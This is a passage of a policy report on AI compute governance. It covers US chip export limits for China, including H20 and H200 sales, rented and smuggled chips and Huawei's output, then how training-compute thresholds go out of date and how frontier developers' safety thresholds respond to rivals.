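The formula includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Their published speeds already include this factor, so one can multiply the published speed by the bit length. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. Like the old MTOPS rating for computers, it requires no test on a real program.

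The second measure was new:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only the area made with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts. The table applies both measures to Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillions per second) | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 limits | Under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
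| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test stops companies from splitting one restricted chip into several permitted ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence.

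A lower band covered weaker chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. It began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Companies could sell these chips to China if they notified the bureau and it raised no objection within 25 days. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, because chips might be diverted through them.

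Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside the lower band. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400. It uses a full-sized H100 chip with much of the arithmetic disabled, and the large area keeps the density below 3.2. The new limits did not cover links or memory, so the H20 kept the H100's fast links and could read its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed often determines how fast a chip runs a finished model, because the chip must read the model's values again for each piece of text. By TPP, the H20 is about a seventh as fast as the H100, but it can match or beat the H100 at some of this work.

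### The H20 and H200 deals

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, citing the risk that China would use it in a supercomputer. The notice to the company referred to memory and link speeds, and officials left the TPP limits unchanged. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the government reversed the decision three months later. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

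President Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% share of the sales. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips at or above the old limits still need a licence, but officials now consider applications for China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s.

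The 2026 rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Its TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900, and the government seems to have chosen it to fit chips already on sale. Nvidia had designed the earlier A800 and H20 to fit limits the government had already set.

An applicant must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that China will receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers have received. An independent laboratory must also test samples in the United States before export. Testing brings the Taiwanese-made chips into the country, where the government could collect its share through a 25% tariff announced the same week.

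Few H200s had reached China by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But he told Congress on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) covers the same testimony.

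The remaining obstacle was largely China's own import controls. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was licensing H200 imports case by case and that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

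### Rented and smuggled chips

A limit on chip shipments to China does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. Some companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. The opportunity to do so arose in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. That framework, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and the trained weights of some models. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade group, had called the system "poorly calibrated" and warned that it could undermine American leadership.

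Quartz (2026) reports doubts about whether Chinese-owned subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had used the gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are faster than the H200, without the required licences. At the end of May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies needed licences wherever they were located, and said this had been the rule since 2023.

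The government moved to control access to rented chips on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies there if the exporter files reports. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt too. The rule also formally repealed the Biden-era system.

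"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s, or

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 of Nvidia's B200s, from the Blackwell generation.

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so that cluster would now be well over the limit if rented abroad. The new rule counts all the chips that serve such customers in a data centre, or in several that work as one, whereas the 1990s limit on computers did not cover clusters. A Chinese company might still rent smaller blocks from unconnected data centres, but they would be of little use for training a single large model.

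Rented chips were valuable to Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research company SemiAnalysis, $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move training to China and run finished models abroad.

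Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now says that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That would be 750,000 to a million chips if each uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

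Known prosecutions cover far fewer chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. A year later, according to PBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He said Nvidia had complied with the controls.

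Several members of Congress want tighter rules. The House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The Washington Sun reported that in early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

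### What moved the limits

| Date | Change | Likely main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits | Security |
| October 2023 | Link test dropped, density added | Security, after the A800 and H800 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Security |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trade bargaining and revenue, with an argument about Chinese competition |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Revenue and American market leadership, with an argument about Chinese competition |
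| November 2026 | Limit on rented chips | Security and pressure from Congress |

Officials tightened the rules when they found that buyers or manufacturers were avoiding them. The November rule also had political causes. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal that had led Huang to resign briefly. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which the bureau issued. The rule appeared as Trump prepared for talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), so officials may have timed it partly to gain leverage.

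Foreign supply did play a part when officials loosened the rules. Lutnick argued in 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Bloomberg reported that officials considered H200 sales less risky because Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, already sold comparable systems. But the bureau did not base the H200 rule on foreign supply. The export regulations already provided for case-by-case review, in certain cases, when an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function, but the bureau added a separate clause for the H200 instead of using that one. It said the change was meant to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

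### Huawei against Nvidia

Chinese competition would be a good reason to sell the H200 if China could get equivalent chips anyway. The table uses the manufacturers' speed figures.

| Chip | Company | On sale | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 15,800 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2024–25 | 36,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2025 | 12,500 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 2026 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | Huawei | Planned for late 2027 | 16,000 |

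By its own schedule, Huawei will reach the H100's TPP about five years after Nvidia did. Its 2026 chip has a lower TPP than the one before it, although it supports shorter number formats that are useful for running models.

The 910C compares well with the chips Nvidia may sell in China. It has more than five times the TPP of the H20, though its memory is about a fifth slower. It has 79% of the H200's TPP and two-thirds of its memory speed. Other Chinese chips are closer to the H20. In September 2025, Chinese state television presented one from Alibaba's chip unit as comparable to the H20.

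Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips and performs 300 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwell chips. According to SemiAnalysis, CloudMatrix uses almost four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. China has plenty of electricity, so this matters less there than it would in many countries.

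Huawei's larger problem is output. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Their combined TPP would be

600,000 × 12,500 = 7.5 billion

which is equal to about 208,000 B200s, while Nvidia sells chips of that class by the million. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These are forecasts, and officials who favoured the H200 sales were more optimistic about Huawei's output. But even several times McGuire's figure would leave a large gap.

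Under the American rules on foreign availability, Huawei's chips could reasonably pass the quality test for the H20. But they fail the quantity test for both the H20 and the H200, since Chinese companies would not be smuggling and renting so many American chips if they could buy enough at home. In 2012, by contrast, one French satellite could supply half-metre images to every customer who wanted them, because selling another copy of an image costs almost nothing.

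### Suppliers in other countries

China is short of chips largely because the United States and other governments limit sales of the machines and parts used to make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. In 2023 Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require licences for some of ASML's older machines too. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, therefore has to use older equipment, which wastes more time and material when making fine circuits.

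These limits have gaps. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 because many older chipmaking machines were still allowed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that TSMC, in Taiwan, had made more than two million Ascend processors that reached Huawei through an intermediary. Each Ascend 910C contains two processors, so that would be enough for about a million chips. Some of what looks like Chinese supply was therefore made in Taiwan. TSMC stopped supplying the intermediary in 2024.

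AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed beside the processor. Two of its three main makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. Huawei stockpiled their memory before the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Huawei has since announced its own, but it will need Chinese factories to make it in large quantities.

American control over foreign companies creates friction with allies. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, and the United States has replaced their standing permission to import equipment with annual licences. Each year, the companies are now unsure whether they can supply their own plants.

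### Did the limits speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The limits gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Cambricon, a Chinese rival, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025. Beijing has also spent heavily on chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made working chips. In its 2023 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security responded to a comment that the controls had boosted Chinese suppliers. It acknowledged the risk and said it had aimed at "key gateway items" that China did not make itself.

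China would have tried to replace American chips even without the limits. It set up a large state chip fund in 2014, and a 2015 plan called for much greater self-sufficiency. But until 2022 its AI companies had little reason to buy worse domestic chips. The limits gave them a reason, which probably made substitution faster.

Relaxing the limits did not reverse the process. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 and restricted imports of the H200 in 2026. Lutnick's hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia can succeed only if the Chinese government lets them buy its chips. An earlier offer might have worked better, because by then Chinese buyers had learned from three years of changing American rules that their supply could stop at any time.

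The argument that controls preserve a gap depends on how much computing power each side has. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's known AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15%. American companies also spent more, so controls cannot explain the whole difference. Chinese developers provide better evidence. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and Moonshot's fears about losing rented chips suggest that this was still true two years later.

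The limits on finished chips create demand for Chinese replacements, while the limits on equipment and memory make it hard for Chinese factories to meet that demand. This shortfall should last longer if the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea keep their restrictions and China does not learn to make the equipment it lacks. A limit on Nvidia's chips alone would probably have weakened much faster.

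On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, software agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but technology already published would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported that exporters have to register sales of the listed technologies in advance until the list is final. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, whereas the United States now restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips even when the chips stay in Malaysia.

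## How do training-compute thresholds go out of date?

Chip limits restrict the computing power a developer can get. Other rules apply to models whose training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), exceeds a threshold. As the threshold goes out of date, the rules start to cover ordinary models. They also miss models below the threshold that have gained the abilities that worried lawmakers. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

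### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | In force |
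| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish information about the model; report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules requires a licence to train or sell a model. The EU figure creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if other evidence justifies it. In California, the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

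All these rules depend on figures that developers supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check those figures.

The federal government took a different approach in 2026, when President Trump signed an order on 3 June calling for a framework for testing advanced models before release, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The resulting framework is voluntary and unpublished. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". That description won't go out of date as a fixed number does, but a developer can't tell from it which models are covered. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though officials told companies in August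 that they might add them.

### The export control on model weights

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security also set a threshold for exporting a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help. The bureau required a licence to send a closed model's weights to any country if training had taken at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It expected to refuse most applications, but exempted companies based in the United States or one of 18 friendly countries and territories if they stored the weights securely. The government dropped this control, along with the Biden-era chip licensing system, before developers had to comply.

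The bureau did not set the threshold below 10²⁶ FLOP because it thought that controlling models trained with less compute would be ineffective. Those models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. The bureau chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

The control did not cover open-weight models at all. The bureau gave several reasons:

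- It knew of no open-weight model that had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret.
- Small companies and independent researchers used open models for purposes such as translation and safety research, and for the time being it thought these benefits outweighed the risks.

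Developers could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a higher allowance linked to the strongest open model. The rule's security guidelines for data centres would not have stopped anyone from intentionally publishing weights, according to the copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

The strongest open model also determined which closed models needed a licence. A closed model was exempt if its training had taken less compute than a developer would need to match that open model on a range of common tests. If matching it had taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that would have been the effective threshold, and it would have risen whenever someone published a stronger open model that took more compute to match.

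The bureau explained this exemption more simply, as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The explanation and the formula could conflict. If a developer inefficiently used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model slightly weaker than the best open one, which others could by then match with 1.5 × 10²⁶, the developer's model would be exempt under the explanation but controlled under the formula. The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to help decide such cases. A commentary in the National Law Review joked about how hard it might be to compare one's own model with the best published one.

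This exemption would have let an American company release its rivals' models from export controls by publishing a strong model of its own. American companies could not loosen the limit on satellite images of Israel in this way, because it depended only on what foreign sellers offered.

The rule did not restrict access through websites and programming interfaces. It mainly targeted theft or diversion of model weights, because a thief who copies the weights once can spread them anywhere. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

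### Ordinary models pass the line

Ansari reports that the compute used to train the most advanced AI models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, developers near the EU's 10²⁵ threshold would reach 10²⁶ in about 20 months.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. That year Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

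| Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 models in total |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 models in total |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | About 14 to 16 new models a year |

The first two ranges are wide because they depend on how much companies invest and how they divide their computing power among models. A relative threshold keeps the number of models covered steadier, but a developer can't be sure whether a planned model will exceed it, because a competitor may finish a larger one first.

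A threshold that covers many models is a serious problem if each model needs a licence. It matters less if developers only have to file reports, although a regulator with 200 reports may overlook the few that deserve attention. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly.

### How fast does the required compute fall?

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP will need

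10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates of g. The table also includes two values between those extremes.

| Time since the first 10²⁶ model | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |
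| Time until 10²⁵ is enough | 25 months | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days, if they work at 40% of their peak speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 chips for the same time, well under the American limit on chips rented abroad to Chinese companies. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it drops from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in two years at g = 10 and in about four at g = 3.

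The last column becomes implausible by the third year, when it implies that a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A yearly factor of 60 might describe a year or two of fast progress on particular tests, but it is a poor basis for a longer forecast.

### What the estimates measure

The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, lists two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 by tracking the fall in the price of using open models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025)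 estimates about 3.5 by relating training compute to the length of the tasks a model can complete.

The higher figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, written in December 2025 by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten common tests. For each score, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line through these points to estimate the yearly rate of improvement. The median across the score levels was 16× per year, and a weighted average was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

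Scher's results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000, so neither summary figure is very reliable. Critics commenting on the post pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on common tests, and that newer models often use more computing power to answer each question. He forecast a figure of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200. One critic still expected the compute needed for a particular high score to fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP within a year, a factor of almost 13.

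Much of the difference between 3 and 60 arises because the studies measure different things. Scher measured how quickly followers can reach, with little compute, a level the leader has already reached. Followers know the goal is achievable, and they can often learn from the leader's published methods or train on its outputs. Ho and colleagues came closer to measuring how much improved methods help the leader. A regulator who wants to know when an ability will appear below a threshold needs the followers' rate, so 3 is probably too low.

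Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of 10 for all training, with a likely range of 2 to 50. It also discusses a criticism that Ho and colleagues could have overstated growth by up to nine times, because their method assumes all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The true rate could therefore be above or below 3.

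Some of the gains also appear only in large training runs. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a transformer, the design behind most modern language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, a method that greatly reduces the compute a leading company needs may help a small developer much less, and the formula would underestimate how long small developers would take to catch up.

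Restricting computing power would not do much to stop algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so failed attempts would add to the computing power actually needed. But researchers with fewer chips would also have used them more carefully, and he concluded that American chip controls were unlikely to slow such research much in rival countries.

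### Other ways to stay below the line

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computing during use. Reasoning models work through long chains of intermediate steps, and a user can run a model many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can work at length. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counts computing during use. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses needed a great deal of it, they might be possible only in large data centres, which a government could monitor.

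Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. By that ratio, a developer could nearly match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although today's models may not compress as well. The EU act's preamble counts the compute used to generate training data, but it does not mention the much larger amount used to train the stronger model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, though later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

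If distillation explains much of the fall in required compute, thresholds may be less fragile than they look. One commenter on Scher's post argued that low-compute models of this kind can appear only after someone has trained a high-compute one. A limit that stopped the largest training runs would then also slow the smaller runs that depend on them. A reporting rule would not have this effect because it allows the largest runs.

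Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, costs far less than training a new one. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded in 2024 that this cost gap would probably keep growing, and that people could use fine-tuning to remove an open model's safeguards. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that many improvements made after the main training were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

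Legislators have tried to account for later changes to a model by adding fine-tuning compute to the original total, as California does. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing the model's safeguards would take a tiny fraction of that.

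Some very capable models have already been trained with less compute than the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3.2-Exp, which it released in September 2025. The model scored about 66 on the index in Scher's data, a level that only one other model in the main data set had reached. The threshold alone would not have covered V3.2-Exp, although the Commission could still have designated it.

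### How far ahead are the leading American models?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A few months earlier it had estimated an average lag of about three months for open-weight models, which was shorter partly because American companies such as Meta had published some of the strongest open models.

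A seven-month lag is long enough for a follower to need much less compute than the leader did. If an American company reaches some ability with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a Chinese company that matches it seven months later would need roughly

- 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at g = 3
- 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at g = 10
- 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at g = 60

In two of the three cases, the Chinese model would be below a 10²⁶ threshold even though it could do the same things. All three Chinese models would be above the EU's threshold.

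Comparisons from late 2026 suggest that the leading closed models were still ahead. In December The Rundown AI reported that Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, passed 65% of the tasks in the company's coding test. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, at ten times the cost. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better than Ergo on two coding tests. It is hard to tell from such results how many months ahead the closed models were, and a lead in coding may not mean an equal lead in the biological or cyber abilities that most worry governments.

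American officials attribute much of the Chinese progress to distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Two months later an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people who knew the Chinese developers described it as one of several causes. Neither side gave a figure. Distillation can't easily explain the improvements that Chinese researchers have published themselves, such as those in DeepSeek's V3, but it probably helps explain how followers catch up so quickly on common tests.

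A control on exporting weights would not have stopped distillation, because distilling a model requires only its answers, and the 2025 rule did not restrict access to those. If open models are only about three months behind closed ones, the rule's exemption for closed models no better than the best open model would also have covered many closed models within months of their release.

### Is a poor measure still a useful filter?

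Defenders of training-compute thresholds argue that they are an easy way to decide, before training begins, which models deserve a closer look. Few people claim that compute measures danger accurately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. A high threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP also spares small developers, and nobody would cross it by accident, because a run of that size costs about $140 million in computing alone at $2 per chip-hour.

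A filter can also give early warning. If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, regulators can learn about them from the few companies above the threshold. On the figures above, they then have between seven months and two years before a developer can get the same abilities with a tenth of the compute. This works only if the regulator tests the largest models promptly and has another way to deal with the smaller ones that follow. Ansari considers thresholds necessary as a first screen but not sufficient, because they cannot govern what happens once a model is in use.

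The defence is much weaker for a ban. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, points out that a ban on models above a compute threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and every model below the threshold is safe. A reporting rule can still work when some models below the threshold are dangerous, if regulators have other ways to find them, but a ban cannot. Barnett therefore expects that a government would have to keep lowering the threshold and also restrict research into better methods.

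### Who can change the number?

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a government fears a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. If it wants to monitor the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising its threshold, but many of the risks it lists would not shrink just because other models became more powerful.

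The rules differ in how easily officials can make such changes:

- **European Union:** The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Ansari notes that the act contains no automatic formula.
- **The 2023 US order:** The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The figure of 10²⁶ applied until then, and the order was revoked before it changed.
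- **The 2025 weight control:** The effective line would have moved with the best published model, without a new rule. Officials would still have had to judge which model was best and how much compute it took to match.
- **California:** The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.
- **New York:** The figure is in the statute, as in California.

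Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using capability tests to update the compute threshold. When a new model matches an older one's results with less compute, the regulator would lower the threshold in proportion. If the older model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the new one 2 × 10²⁵, the threshold would fall to a fifth of its former level. This would suit a government worried about fixed capabilities, but the tests would need a wide safety margin, and developers could distort the results by training their models for the tests.

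A government can also publish a schedule in advance. The bureau did this in 2025 for its limits on chip exports to approved data-centre companies. The limits were to rise eightfold by 2027, to keep each buyer about a year behind the largest clusters. Companies then know what to expect, but the schedule is only as accurate as the forecast it is based on. Legislatures are even slower to act. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, it will have fallen by that much since the law took effect.

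## Do AI developers' own capability thresholds give way to rivals?

Leading AI developers have safety policies with thresholds for what a model can do, whereas training-compute laws count the operations used to build it. OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival releases a comparable system, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because rivals might not do the same. Neither company is publicly known to have weakened a safeguard in response to a particular release by a rival. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release, without waiting for its rivals.

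### What the thresholds describe

Twelve developers had such policies when METR, an independent group that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. "High" capabilities make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" ones open a new route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers some of the same ground:

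| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons |
| AI research | High: like giving every researcher a strong engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Can replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress at twice the earlier rate |
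| Cyberattacks | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | No separate threshold |

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The company must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the change.

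Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds differ. If research at both companies sped up threefold, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would not have reached its Critical threshold, which is fivefold. This difference makes it hard to say when a rival's system is "comparable".

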